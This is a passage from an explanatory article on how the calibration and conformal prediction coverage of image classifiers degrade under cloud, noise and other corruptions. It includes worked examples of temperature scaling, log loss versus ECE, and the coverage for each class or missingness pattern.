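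ECE on clean images barely predicted ECE under cloud. Swin-Tiny and Prithvi had the two highest values on clean images, 0.064 and 0.062. At cloud severity 3, Swin-Tiny had the lowest ECE, 0.09, while Prithvi's was 0.59.

Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between clean images and cloud severity 3, τ was 0.07 for the ECE rankings and 0.39 for the accuracy rankings. Reducing the training data also changed the ECE ranking more than the accuracy ranking. When the final layer was trained on 1% of the data instead of 75%, τ was 0.28 for ECE and 0.75 for accuracy.

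They also tested five datasets where the network labels every pixel, using noise and blur but no artificial cloud. Under sensor noise, neither the accuracy ranking nor the calibration ranking held.

None of three common remedies restored calibration:

- Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images per dataset, left the geospatial models' ECE at cloud severity 3 almost unchanged, at 0.403 instead of 0.400.
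- Averaging five separately trained final layers helped most networks at that severity, but large errors remained.
- Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the function it learns, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

### Why the measures disagree

Lehmann and colleagues report that temperature scaling worsened average ECE from cloud severity 4 onward but still improved log loss at severity 5. Their detailed results show slightly worse ECE even at severity 3. At severity 5, averaged across the 16 networks, ECE rose by 0.010 and the Brier score by 0.006, while log loss fell by 0.31.

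Nearly all of the average improvement in log loss from temperature scaling comes from Prithvi, whose log loss fell by 4.94. Without Prithvi, the average change is −0.006, and log loss got worse for eight of the 16 networks. The average improvement is therefore misleading about the effect on a typical network.

This can happen because log loss has no upper limit. Suppose two binary classifiers are each right half the time under cloud. Classifier A always outputs a logit of 14 for its predicted class, and its temperature, fitted on clean images, is 2. Classifier B always outputs a logit of 1, and its temperature is 0.5.

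| | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 → 0.499 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 7.00 → 3.50 |
| B | 0.231 → 0.381 | 0.61 → 0.79 | 0.81 → 1.13 |
| Average | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 3.91 → 2.31 |

Scaling lowers A's confidence from 0.999999 to 0.999. This halves its log loss, but anyone who acts on predictions above 0.99 would still act on all of them. B becomes much more overconfident, but its log loss rises by far less than A's falls. Both scores measure calibration correctly here, since temperature scaling keeps the groups the same, but log loss weights probabilities near zero very heavily. Reporting the change for each network, or the median change, would prevent one extreme case from determining the result.

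The disagreement between accuracy and excess area has a different cause. On clean images, the rankings by accuracy and by excess area agreed well (τ of about 0.73), with about 86% of pairs in the same order. Under cloud and sensor noise, τ fell as low as −0.53, with about three quarters of pairs in opposite orders.

Much of this reversal probably follows from the formula for useless confidence. Under that formula, excess area is highest at 37% accuracy and falls on either side, so below 37% a less accurate classifier gets a better score. For example, a classifier that is right 15% of the time has an excess area of 0.28, and one that is right 5% of the time has 0.15. Lehmann and colleagues give a similar explanation for why excess area fell again at the higher levels of sensor noise.

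They also conclude that discarding the least confident predictions doesn't avoid the confident errors. Discarding the bottom 10% improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to about zero as severity increased. This is partly because low accuracy limits the possible gain. At 15% accuracy, discarding 10% of the predictions can raise accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points, even if every discarded prediction is wrong.

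The excess area suggests that confidence still helped a little to identify errors under heavy cloud. If confidence were useless for this, the excess area would be about 0.15 at the average accuracy on clean images and 0.28 at the average accuracy at cloud severity 5. The measured area is about 25% of that value on clean images and 70% at severity 5. The comparison is rough because accuracy differed between networks, but it supports the paper's main point that confidence is a much poorer guide to errors under heavy cloud.

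### Prediction sets

Instead of one class and a confidence, a classifier can output a set of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. Split conformal prediction builds such sets from any classifier:

1. For each of n labelled examples that weren't used in training, compute the score 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true class.
2. Sort the scores and take number 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
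3. For a new input, include every class whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is at or below the threshold.

With 499 examples, the threshold is the 450th smallest score. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. For the X-ray output of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the set is "clear" and "viral pneumonia".

Coverage now means the share of sets that contain the true class. It is at least 90% on average, even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated. This is because the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 500 places among the sorted scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 450. This requires the new example to be exchangeable with the old ones, which in practice means it comes from the same distribution.

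Measuring coverage on labelled data shows whether prediction sets omit the true class too often, but not whether the sets are useful. A program that ignores the input and outputs the full set of classes 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise has exactly 90% coverage. Measuring the average set size as well would reveal the problem.

### Coverage for each missingness pattern

The 90% is an average over all inputs, so it can hide failures in the same way as ECE. If 80% of records are complete and their sets have 95% coverage, coverage on the other 20% can be as low as 70%, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. If a pattern makes up only 2% of records, its coverage could be zero as long as coverage on the rest is 92%.

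A separate threshold for each pattern corrects the average coverage for that pattern, as long as new records with the pattern resemble the old ones. But a pattern with fewer than nine labelled records has no usable threshold at the 90% level, because the score needed in step 2 would be past the end of the list, so its sets must contain every class. Even with 300 records, a threshold's coverage typically differs from 90% by about 1.7 points.

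Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, study the same problem for classes instead of patterns. In one of their ImageNet experiments, coverage averaged 90.4% over 300 classes but was 65.8% for the worst class. They use the final layer's weights to estimate a separate threshold for classes with no calibration examples. On average, this raised the worst class's coverage by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 11.0) without making the prediction sets larger.

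They also found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, even a correction computed from the test labels produced no measurable gain in worst-class coverage. A similar limit probably applies to claims about the worst-covered missingness pattern.

### Clean thresholds on corrupted images

Octadion and colleagues also set thresholds for 90% coverage on clean ImageNet photographs and applied them to 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C. Coverage was below 90% for every corruption and averaged about 56% at severity 3 and 28% at severity 5.

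| Corruption | Severity | Coverage | Average set size | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 0.841 | 1.35 | 6% |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 0.522 | 1.31 | 18% |
| Elastic distortion | 5 | 0.264 | 1.42 | 16% |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 0.096 | 0.64 | 55% |
| Reduced contrast | 5 | 0.053 | 0.32 | 76% |

Reduced contrast has the lowest coverage, but the failure is easy to notice because three quarters of the images get an empty set, which means that the network gave no class enough probability to pass the threshold. Only about 22% of the non-empty sets contain the true class.

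Elastic distortion may be more dangerous in practice. Most prediction sets contain at least one class and look much like those for clean images, but about two thirds of the non-empty sets omit the true class. Neither the set size nor the number of empty sets would show how often this happens, so measuring it requires checking coverage on labelled images.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use unlabelled images from the new setting to reduce the loss of coverage. The true class of each image is unknown, but its score must lie between the lowest and highest class scores for that image. These limits give an upper bound on the loss of coverage, averaged over all target levels. The method then reweights the old labelled examples to make this bound as small as possible.

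They acknowledge that the bound can be loose when nothing is known about the kind of shift. Restoring coverage also doesn't recover the information that corruption destroyed. If a network can barely recognise anything at the lowest contrast, a set with 90% coverage may need hundreds of the 1,000 classes.
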